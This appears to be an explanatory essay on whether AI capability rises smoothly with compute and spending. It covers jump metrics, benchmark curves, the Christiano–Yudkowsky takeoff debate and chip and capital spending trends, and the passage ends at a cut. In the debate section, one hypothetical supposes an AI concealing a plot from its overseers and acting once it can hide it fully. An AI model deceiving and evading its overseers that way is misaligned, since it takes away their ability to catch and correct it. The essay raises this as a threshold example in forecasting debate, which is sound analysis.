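# Does AI capability grow as smoothly as the compute and money behind it?

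## Smooth inputs, smooth outputs and how a jump is measured

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A company trains one by having computers work through huge amounts of text and practice tasks, adjusting those numbers slightly along the way. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers call compute and count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a calculation such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Compute costs money, and purchases of it have grown fairly steadily. According to *Trends in AI*, a set of charts from the research institute Epoch AI, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

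Some forecasters infer from that regularity that AI capability will grow regularly too. Others accept that the inputs grow regularly but reject the inference, since capability need not rise in proportion to them. The disagreement matters for safety testing. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, points out that if capability grows predictably, people can try out safety measures on weaker systems and expect them to carry over to somewhat stronger ones. If capability jumps, people learn much less about this year's model from testing last year's.

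### From money to economic value

Several links lie between a dollar and a useful piece of work, and any of them can bend the line.

The reference chip in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, is Nvidia's H100, which cost about $30,000 and did roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP a second. Each dollar therefore bought about $10^{18}$ FLOP a year. Buyers of many thousands of chips pay more for each unit of compute, because they also need power, cooling and fast connections, and because the chip industry cannot expand quickly without its costs rising.

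A company trains a model by running many chips together for weeks or months, and the training compute is the number of chips times their speed times the duration. Epoch AI found that all three have grown among leading models since 2018, by about 1.7 times a year for the number of chips, 1.4 for speed and 1.5 for duration. Chip speed rises in steps, one for each generation of hardware, so even the growth in compute looks smooth only over several years.

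Better algorithms and data let a company reach the same capability with less compute. Forecasters account for this by multiplying physical training compute by the efficiency gain to get "effective compute". In Epoch AI's newsletter, one of its researchers gives a best guess of tenfold a year for that gain, but his 80% range runs from twofold to fiftyfold, so the rate is very uncertain. Simple multiplication may also be inaccurate, because the gain can depend on how much compute is used. In one comparison he cites, the Transformer (the design behind current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP.

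Increasing effective compute produces more capable models, and researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Most benchmarks stop being informative within one to three years, because by then the best models answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Test scores are an imperfect measure of how well a model can do real work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded the answers of 41 language models to about 12,000 examples of text-based job tasks and found 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. But the survey gave each model all the information it needed. An employer has to gather that information, satisfy regulators and pay for installation before the model's ability produces economic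 value. *GATE* simulates this whole process, as well as the reinvestment of part of the extra output in chips. To keep the simulation solvable, it leaves out limits on data and uses effective compute as a proxy for everything that determines a system's ability.

### Kinks, jumps and thresholds

Progress is smooth when the level has no sudden steps and the rate of change shifts only gradually. A kink is a lasting change in the slope of a trend, with no step in its level. A jump is a sudden gain equal to a stated number of years of progress at the earlier rate. A threshold is a level of ability at which something first becomes possible or useful.

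Thresholds can turn smooth progress in one quantity into a jump in another. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the speed record for crossing the Atlantic. Powered flight began in 1903, and aircraft gradually gained speed and range, but ships kept the record because no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. In 1919 Alcock and Brown flew a modified bomber across in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped that year because a plane finally had enough range to cross, while aircraft speed had been rising gradually for years.

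Progress can be fast and still continuous. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this to Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart lie at nearly the same height but the face is still steep. It was discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs (by economic value) to being able to do all of them in about three years, with no break in the curve. Progress can also be slow and discontinuous, with years of gradual improvement and an occasional jump.

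Writers on "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, often use "fast" and "discontinuous" as synonyms. CeSIA distinguishes the two by counting even very rapid growth as continuous if people could have predicted it by extrapolating from an earlier pattern. This definition is looser than the mathematical one but more useful here, because the available data is a list of dated models rather than a continuous measurement of AI ability.

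### Counting a jump in years

Surprise needs a yardstick, and AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* supplies one. (AI Impacts is the research group behind Grace's study.) Take the last record $y_0$, set at time $t_0$, the new record $y_1$ at time $t_1$, and the earlier rate of progress $r$ per year. The size of the jump in years is

$$J = \frac{y_1 - y_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0).$$

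Suppose the best score on a test is 40 points and has been rising by 5 points a year. One year later, a new system scores 65. The 25-point gain equals five years of progress at the old rate but took only one, so the jump is four years. If the score of 65 had come after five years without a new record, the jump would be zero, because 65 would be on trend. If the record goes back to rising by 5 points a year after a four-year jump, the jump was a one-off. If it keeps rising by 25 points a year, the growth rate has changed, and AI Impacts starts a new trend after two such jumps in a row.

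For a quantity that grows exponentially, the calculation uses doublings instead of points. If the quantity has doubled every year and then rises from 40 to 320 in one year, it has doubled three times. That is three years of growth at the old rate, two more than expected, so the jump is two years.

The weak spot is $r$, because it depends on a judgment about the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if the earlier trend in ship size was linear or exponential. Grace noticed that the sizes of British warships, which she used as a stand-in for ships in general, had followed a steeper curve, a hyperbola. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years early.

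AI Impacts reports only jumps of ten years or more and calls those of a hundred years "large". These cut-offs would exclude nearly every jump of interest in AI, where the trends are only a few years old. If compute grows fivefold a year, even a two-year jump matches what a company would otherwise get from 25 times the compute.

Jumps also tend to coincide with changes in growth rate. Of the 38 trends that Grace's group examined, 15 had a relatively sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. This is at most a hint, because Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking and her group had looked specifically for abrupt cases. Still, it gives forecasters some reason not to assume that the old growth rate will return after a jump.

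### How a steady input gives an abrupt output

Write $x(t)$ for the input at time $t$ and $y = f(x(t))$ for the ability that results. The chain rule of calculus gives the speed at which ability changes:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f'(x)\,\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

The right-hand side is the product of $f'(x)$, the slope of the curve that links input to ability, and $dx/dt$, the rate at which the input grows. If $dx/dt$ is constant, any change in the growth rate of $y$ comes from $f'(x)$. Where $f$ is steep, $y$ rises quickly even though $x$ is growing at the same rate as before.

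To put figures on this, measure $x$ in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, of training compute. Fivefold growth a year is then 0.7 OOM a year, because $10^{0.7}$ is about 5. Assume for now that this pace holds. For $f$, take the S-shaped logistic curve that is standard for test scores:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x-c)/w}}.$$

Here $c$ is the amount of compute at which the score reaches 50%, and $w$ is the width of the curve in orders of magnitude. The score rises from 10% to 90% as compute grows by $2\ln 9 \times w$, or about $4.4w$, orders of magnitude. Epoch AI fits the same shape to each benchmark in its index, with the model's ability on the horizontal axis. Compute can replace ability there as long as ability rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

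| Width $w$ (OOM) | Compute needed to go from 10% to 90% | Time at 0.7 OOM a year | Score after a tenfold increase in compute, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 OOM | 7.5 months | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 OOM | 23 months | 76% |
| 1 | 4.4 OOM | 6.3 years | 23% |

With the same steady growth in compute, a system goes from near-failure to near-mastery in well under a year in the top row and in most of a decade in the bottom row. Software progress would shorten all these times. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, effective compute grows by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, and the times in the top and bottom rows fall to about three months and 2.6 years.

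A logistic curve also gives poor warning of a coming rise. Its slope at a score of 1% is about a twenty-fifth of its slope at 50%, so someone watching only the score sees almost no change for a long time, even as ability grows. Epoch AI points out that near 0% and 100%, a wide range of abilities gives much the same score. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. It is hard to tell from these scores how far GPT-4 was above the level of GSM8K or below the competition level.

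The width of a test's curve depends largely on its mix of questions. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that questions of roughly equal difficulty make a test very sensitive within a narrow band of ability, while questions of very different difficulty make it less sensitive over a wide band. The same reasoning applies to work in general. Suppose there are a hundred tasks, each with a steep curve of width 0.1, and their midpoints are evenly spaced over five orders of magnitude of compute. AI goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding at any single task in 7.5 months, but the share of tasks it can do rises steadily by 14 percentage points a year for about seven years.

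So someone whose job consists of one such task sees a sudden change, while an economist who counts all hundred sees a steady trend, and both are right. The total rises steadily because the midpoints are scattered. If many of them were close together, or if all hundred tasks depended on one shared skill, the total would jump too. Much of the dispute over smooth progress depends on how scattered the midpoints are, and we can't work that out with calculus.

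Mertens and colleagues have some evidence for scatter, or at least for a gradual decline in success as tasks get longer. They fitted logistic curves to AI's success rate on job tasks against the time the tasks take people. Starting from a success rate of 60%, tasks ten times as long had a rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. Their curve has a slope of −0.27, compared with −1.08 for data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on software and research tasks. They attribute the gap mainly to the kind of task, since METR's tasks tend to have one correct result and office work often does not. Their survey included only tasks that fit into a single prompt, with answers of no more than 700 words, so it does not cover failures that arise in long projects with many people and files.

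### Models arrive one at a time

The formula treats compute as growing continuously, but companies release models months apart. If a new model uses ten times the compute of the last one, compute rises by one order of magnitude (OOM) in a single step, equal to about 17 months of growth at 0.7 OOM a year. The last column of the table shows the effect of such a step on scores. On the steepest curve, the score goes from 10% to practically 100%, with no model in between.

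This need not be a jump when measured in years. If the new model comes 17 months after its predecessor, the elapsed time cancels the gain and $J$ is zero. If it comes after six months, the compute is about 11 months early. To tell whether a striking release broke the trend, a forecaster therefore has to know how much better the model is, what went into it and how long after its predecessor it came.

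*GATE* ignores the gaps and lets training compute accumulate continuously. It argues that exact dates matter little because, when budgets grow exponentially, the latest additions make up most of the total. It also argues that companies train in many overlapping phases and can release early versions. This seems fair for simulating how the economy develops over decades, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what the next model will be able to do, because on a steep curve 17 months of trend covers the entire rise.

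### What a change of scale can hide

A quantity that doubles every year curves sharply upward on a linear chart and forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. Both charts are accurate, so "it shot up" is a weak claim unless the reader knows which scale was used. The ECI is designed to be linear, meaning that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI noted that, when the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The same models can therefore gain index points at a constant rate while their time horizons grow exponentially.

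Mertens and colleagues find that the length of task the best models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds fast. In the same regression, the success rate at a given length rises by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, which sounds gradual. Success rates fall so slowly as tasks get longer that a small improvement in them greatly increases the length at which models reach any given rate. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rate as their measure of speed.

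A true step remains a step under any continuous change to the vertical scale that keeps higher values higher. A kink also survives if the change of scale is smooth, because the slopes just before and just after it are multiplied by the same factor. A trend that doubled its pace overnight therefore still shows a doubling there. Gradual acceleration can disappear, since a logarithmic scale can turn it into a straight line. The size of a jump measured in years of earlier progress can also change, because it depends on whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential. With only a few dated models, the curve alone cannot distinguish a true step from a very steep stretch. Telling them apart requires finding out what happened to the inputs in between.

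## Paul Christiano's 2018 argument and Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply

In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, published what became the standard argument for expecting AI to improve gradually all the way past human level. His blog essay *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) relied less on any measured trend than on how people develop and pay for valuable things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects AI to become lethally powerful with little warning, replied in September 2021. In the published chat log (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he comments on the essay passage by passage, and the two then look for something to bet on.

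### Christiano's premises

Christiano argues that it is easier to work out how to do something fairly well than very well, so someone will build a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of a human mind, before anyone builds AGI itself.

Christiano then claims that the slightly worse version would bring economic growth almost as fast, and military power almost as great, as the full version. This is a claim about both the curve $f$ that links inputs to ability and the step from ability to usefulness. If he is right, a little more input can't turn a minor tool into an overwhelming one.

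Christiano's next argument is about money. Suppose a company can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world. He argues that half that sum, spent six months earlier, would almost certainly have paid for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and that its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months. He concludes that someone will already have built the weaker AI. The company with the stronger system will then have rivals with systems nearly as good, so competition makes progress steady instead of sudden.

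Christiano also argues that the curve itself has no sudden jumps, because AI companies want to build useful systems. If some ingredient makes a system much more useful, they will add a crude version early, even if it makes the system slower or more expensive. A quantity tends to change steadily when many people are trying to improve it, but it can change all at once when nobody is.

| Premise | What it concerns | What would break it |
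|---|---|---|
| A worse version comes first | Inputs: what people know how to build | The worse version comes only days earlier |
| The worse version matters almost as much | The step from ability to usefulness | A task that pays only when done completely |
| Many well-funded groups pursue anything valuable | Inputs: money and effort | Investors overlook the approach that works |
| Builders aim for usefulness, so usefulness rises steadily | The step from inputs to ability | A small change of design that brings a huge gain |

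Historical evidence partly supports the conclusion. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing reason to put the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", though AI Impacts adds that many thinkers disagree.

### World output as the test

Christiano made "gradual" testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with 3% or 4% in recent decades. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise any one-year doubling would satisfy the prediction, because output would also at least double over a four-year period containing that year.

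A takeoff can last only a few years and still count as slow. If the growth rate doubles every year, output might grow by about 3%, 6%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% over six years. In the four years before the last one, output multiplies by $1.0625 \times 1.125 \times 1.25 \times 1.5 \approx 2.2$, so the takeoff is slow by this test. If the growth rate triples every year, output multiplies by only about 1.6 over the same four years, and the takeoff counts as fast. The AI researcher Richard Ngo writes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* that even Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view allows. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

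Yudkowsky rejects world output as a measure of AI progress. He expects it to grow about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, with no period of very rapid growth first. He thinks regulators, immigration law and planning rules determine how fast the economy grows, and that better technology hardly changes them. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time when approval takes years. If he is right, world output would grow smoothly even if AI ability jumped, so steady growth wouldn't show that ability was rising gradually. The criticism is fair, but nobody can check Yudkowsky's own forecast beforehand either, because he predicts no visible effect until the end.

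### Precursors that count for little

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version will exist but denies that much follows from it. An hour before the first nuclear pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but those prototypes did not fly at a fifth of its speed. Yudkowsky's point is that Christiano's premise gives the order of events but not the time between them. The premise holds whether the precursor comes two hours earlier or five years earlier.

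Yudkowsky also doubts that having most of a technology produces most of its effect. AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added few new ideas to existing AI but still broke the trend in computer Go. No company had both 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and no earlier cryptocurrency carried a tenth of Bitcoin's traffic. Sometimes the threshold comes from an AI's surroundings, and a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour. An AI that could hide only 95% of a plot from its overseers would do nothing, because they would catch it, whereas an AI that could hide everything might act.

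Christiano answers that he has no strong view about shares of the technology. His claim about performance is that earlier systems could do practically the same thing as the decisive system, only more slowly. If one system can improve itself to dominance in a day, he argues, a system years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have done it first. He thinks what matters is whether people build the first version before or after it would be a very big deal, and he bets on before. His example was Codex, OpenAI's programming model, which was new in 2021. It was a far better demonstration than anything before it but, in his view, still not useful.

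This answer works for tasks where a worse performance still has some value, such as drafting code that a person will correct. It works badly where only complete success counts, as in Yudkowsky's example of the hidden plot. The Amazon and Bitcoin examples are weaker, because in markets where one firm takes most of the business, a small advantage in quality produces a large advantage in market share. They show that rewards can jump, but not that the product's usefulness did.

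### The nuclear pile

Christiano wrote that before any AI is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied with nuclear physics. In a pile, each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split further atoms. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, so after $n$ generations

$$N_n = N_0\,k^n.$$

Over ten thousand generations, the reaction shrinks to about 0.005% of its starting size at $k = 0.999$ and grows to about 22,000 times its starting size at $k = 1.001$. If AI systems find improvements that help them find more, a similar threshold may separate a loop that dies out from one that runs away. A mediocre self-improver might then appear a month or an hour before a great one.

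Christiano thinks this leaves out the people who are already improving AI. If human researchers make progress $H$ in a year and AI systems make progress $A$ on their own, the total is $H + A$. When $A$ equals $H$, the field moves twice as fast as before, which people would notice. For the pace to jump straight to a hundred times $H$, AI would have to go from contributing almost nothing to contributing a hundred times as much as the humans, with no usable system in between. Christiano instead expects doubling times to shorten in steps, say from twelve months to six and then three. That is still drastic, since the series $12 + 6 + 3 + \dots$ adds up to only 24 months. Tom Davidson later modeled this kind of handover numerically.

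Christiano concedes one exception. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, and then change their minds one day.

The pile supports part of each side's argument. Below the threshold, a pile that receives a steady trickle of stray neutrons multiplies them by $1/(1-k)$: 10 times at $k = 0.9$, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago tracked the reciprocal of the neutron count as they added layers, and used its fall towards zero to predict the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. The change was abrupt, but measuring the right quantity made it predictable. The corresponding quantity for AI would be how much AI speeds up AI research.

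### Which curve to plot

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone has a way to measure how fast researchers improve AI, and asked what the vertical axis would be. He says that whatever happens, people will look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one. A commenter on the debate later made the same complaint about Go. An internal plot of the playing strength of DeepMind's programs over four years would probably have been continuous, but nobody outside the company could see it. The commenter added that with enough freedom to choose the measure and the period, one can always find a line that fits.

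Christiano names measures that could be fixed in advance, such as the compute needed to do a given task, which falls as methods improve, and the output quality or revenue that a fixed budget buys. For Go, he would plot Elo, the standard rating of playing strength, against time and against research spending. In a second conversation that month, published with the AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether neural networks would even stand out on a graph of chess engines over time.

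In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that Go programs were improving by about one amateur grade a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol about two years later. At the earlier rate of progress, that is a jump of about eight years over the trend outsiders could see. Christiano estimates the jump at "a few years", and the two figures differ partly because of what he thinks should be held fixed.

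### How much money came before the breakthrough

Christiano would hold investment fixed when judging whether progress is smooth. Before AlphaGo, small teams and individual programmers set the state of the art in Go. He says progress jumps when a large laboratory takes over from them, because easy gains remain wherever few people have looked. He expected the companies that automate AI research to be spending hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars by then, so no team could surprise the field as DeepMind had. He also said that a leap in research spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view.

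Yudkowsky objects that builders do not know in advance what will work, so even plentiful money can go to the wrong place. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's notion of "secrets", facts that people could know but few do. The Wright Flyer was a tiny part of what the world spent on vehicles, and the first atomic pile a tiny part of military research. When AlphaGo was built, companies were spending billions on better software, but no other medium-sized team with Google's chips was building such a system. A project may also fail until somebody supplies one missing technique, and then work at once. Christiano agrees that this happens to individual projects all the time, but denies that it happens to the best system in a crowded field, whose builders have already made the easy improvements.

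Events have so far favored Christiano on this premise. Yudkowsky thought it imaginable, but less likely, that powerful AI would come out of the gold rush. Since 2021 the strongest general systems have come from it, with several rich companies training similar models and spending more after each demonstrated success. That makes it harder for one team to take the lead unexpectedly. It is much weaker evidence about whether capability grows smoothly, because the whole industry could reach a sudden jump at the same time.

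### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky argues from evolution, the one case in which general intelligence has emerged. Human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees a few million years ago, their brains grew gradually, and natural selection had time to change only a limited number of genes. Yet humans build nuclear plants and have gone to the Moon, while chimpanzees have come nowhere near either. Abilities that helped our ancestors chip handaxes and outwit one another also turned out to work for chemistry and metallurgy. Yudkowsky concludes that for some possible minds, a small change in design enormously widens the range of things they can do.

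Christiano argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and bred, largely regardless of their skill at technology or building up culture. A skill that isn't being selected for can improve suddenly, as a neglected feature of a product can. AI companies do select for usefulness, so they should find the valuable changes early. Yudkowsky replies that this difference only removes a piece of evidence for sudden jumps and does not show that AI capability will grow smoothly.

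*Continuing the takeoffs debate* turns this into the more answerable question of why chimpanzees lack advanced culture. Ngo gives 45% to the explanation that selection did not directly favour it, which supports Christiano's argument. He gives 40% to culture being of little use to an animal without other skills, and 15% to its being too complex for such an animal to acquire. He says these are very rough guesses.

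The 40% case rests on a simple calculation. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability $p$, the skill passes along a chain of average length $1/(1-p)$. Raising $p$ from 90% to 95% lengthens the chain from 10 to 20, and at 99% it reaches 100. Small, steady gains in copying accuracy therefore sharply increase how much culture can accumulate. Choosing a better target for selection doesn't change this formula, but it does make progress smoother if people would use the intermediate stages. A commenter on Ngo's post argued that even clumsy researchers would produce continuous progress as long as they kept judging systems by their usefulness.

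Ngo also doubts that researchers reliably spot simple improvements, since the field neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. He adds that steady growth in compute covers the gaps between insights if compute and insight substitute for each other. If they are complements, an idea that arrives late, when compute is plentiful, brings a bigger jump than it would have brought earlier. Ngo leaned tentatively towards complements for modern AI, but writing the post moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

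It is hard to learn more than that from the comparison, because the transition happened once and the intermediate species are extinct, so nobody can measure how useful a slightly worse human was.

### Looking for a bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the September chat trying to turn their disagreement into a bet. Christiano guessed that Codex's revenue would climb quickly to somewhere under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would surprise him, so he could only offer to bet against Christiano's curve. Both saw that revenue is a poor measure, because competition can hold prices far below the value of the product. Christiano's guess turned out much too low for programming tools in general. Starting from $10 million in 2021, annual doubling gives $160 million in 2025, and late that year Anthropic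 announced that Claude Code alone had reached an annualised $1 billion, six months after its public release.

Christiano also expected competition to erode the large markup on Nvidia's chips, and he had bet money on this. Over the previous year his other semiconductor holdings had risen 50% while Nvidia rose 70%, and he said he liked the bet even more for the next year. Nvidia's gross margin then rose from about 65% in its 2022 financial year to about 75% in its 2025 financial year. This was a side bet, but it tested his premise that rivals compete away large gains. For several years they did not, even with a great deal of money at stake.

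They came closest to a bet on world growth. Christiano thought it very likely that output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that such growth, if it clearly came from AI, would look like Christiano's forecast coming true. But Yudkowsky could not win the bet until the catastrophe itself. Christiano mainly learned from the chat that Yudkowsky also did not expect a model to suddenly start earning fortunes, even if he thought one could suddenly end the world. With regulation holding back profits, the two men predicted much the same visible events.

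### The Mathematical Olympiad

In a later exchange, in November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky did give numerical forecasts. These were about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school pupils from around the world get nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Christiano recorded the forecasts in a February 2022 post, *The IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. They estimated the probability that "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold" in one of the years 2022 to 2025, under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest that researchers had proposed for AI systems. Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano also put less than 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem under the same conditions.

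In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, but took up to three days on some problems. A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, writing its proofs in ordinary English within the time limit. The contest's graders marked Google's entry, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Both models solved five problems and failed on the sixth and hardest. Yudkowsky therefore had the better forecast on the gold medal, but the 2025 models did not achieve the less likely event, solving the hardest problem.

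Yudkowsky had given the result a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so it was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast. Someone who had given Yudkowsky's general outlook a one-in-three chance of being right should now give it one in two. Christiano had proposed a similar update beforehand, saying that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, a factor of two, and would raise Christiano's own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 50%.

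I think the medal is weaker evidence than that against smooth progress. The forecasts were about a date, and AI can get there early without a jump, as the silver-level score in 2024 suggests. Christiano had also warned that little money had gone into automated proof and that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and he allows for surprises in those conditions. Nor was 16% a confident prediction. The medal is better evidence that Christiano's error bars were too narrow than that AI ability improves in sudden jumps.

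### Later judgments

In *paulfchristiano's Shortform*, Christiano later restated the dispute as a question of how much AI will earn before growth becomes explosive. On the slow view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before that happens. For the fast view, he suggested a range from $10 million to $10 trillion. He guessed that revenue from large general models would be about $1 billion in 2023 and $10 billion two or three years later. OpenAI's revenue alone was running at $10 billion a year in 2025.

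If the fast view spreads its probability evenly over those six factors of ten, passing $10 billion has ruled out half of it. That is a factor of two in Christiano's favour, about as strong as the Olympiad evidence for Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky could object to the range, since he said in 2021 that he could imagine a hundred-billion-dollar industry of AI companions before the end.

In a later comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a writer who is evidently Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by the doubling test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%, which brought him closer to Yudkowsky on speed. But he moved further from Yudkowsky on the likelihood of sudden jumps. Nearly all the fast scenarios he still takes seriously are close to the line between fast and slow, and he put less than 10% on AI going from minor to overwhelming with no stage in between.

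Yudkowsky has not softened his conclusion. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One participant in the debate over the essay said he was mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been so far, but that most of the dispute was never about smoothness. He still expected the essay's central predictions to fail and was willing to bet on it at two to one. Another commenter thinks takeoff has already begun, with systems that speed up programming and mathematics, under conditions quite unlike those people used to model. Someone replied in defense of Christiano, who had forecast that very powerful AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed a great deal. His test of that forecast remains open, because world output has not yet doubled within any four-year period, let alone within one year.

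## Spending and computing power since 2020

Christiano's argument assumes that rich companies pay for each useful step as it becomes possible, and he said that a tenfold increase in research spending within a year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. Spending has not jumped that abruptly since 2020. But money and compute have grown less evenly than the fivefold yearly trend suggests, and the rush after ChatGPT gives some idea of how companies react once they see what an AI system can do.

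### The largest runs and the best models

Epoch AI gets the fivefold figure, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times a year, by tracking the five language models with the most training compute. Their compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and cheaper computing accounts for roughly the rest of the growth in compute. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found similar growth, of four to five times a year, among all notable models, frontier models, the top language models and the top models within leading companies.

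The largest training runs have not always produced the best models, though. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4 came out, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute. Fivefold growth a year would have multiplied compute by $5^{2.5}$, or about 56, over that period. Some companies trained much larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but these did not clearly beat their rivals. The fivefold trend is therefore a poor explanation for the progress of the best models in those years, because most of them did not use that much compute.

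GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out a little over five months earlier, even though OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each previous whole-numbered generation. Most of the compute for a language model used to go into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Methods that arrived with the first reasoning models in September 2024 made the later stages, called post-training, much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

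OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, experiments and training data to do so while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming.

The final training run is also only part of what a model costs to develop. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to projections that Epoch AI took from press reports. The final run therefore probably shrank between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 while spending on research and development compute rose by about 80%.

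### The surge of 2023

Chip sales give a broader measure, because they cover everyone who buys AI hardware. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At the later rate, sixfold growth would have taken

$$\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 2.5} \approx 2 \text{ years}.$$

The surge therefore produced about two years of growth in one year, measured at the later rate. The comparison uses that rate because Epoch AI's figures do not include a comparable one for the years before 2023. The surge was larger in dollars. Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 and then grew about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fourfold growth at that later rate takes 2.6 years.

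ChatGPT was probably not the only cause. Nvidia's H100 chip was new at the time, and Epoch AI says it led the surge. Chips also improve in spurts. Computing power per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. Growth in chip sales may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

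Growth is less smooth for single suppliers than for the market as a whole. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and more powerful chips accounted for the rest. The market as a whole takes nine months to double.

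The surge of 2023 had no obvious effect on the trend in the largest training runs. One likely reason is that the leading developers use a fairly small share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest goes to smaller AI companies, systems that choose advertisements and posts, and AI for images, biology and robots. A demonstration can therefore cause a rush for chips without a matching increase in the compute used to train the next large model.

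### Capital spending

A few very large companies own the data centers that hold most AI chips. Their capital spending, which goes to long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, has grown more steadily than chip sales. According to company accounts totaled in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on such assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% of what they spent in all of 2024.

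| Period | Capital spending of the four companies | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $250 billion | |
| 2025 | about $425 billion | about 70% |
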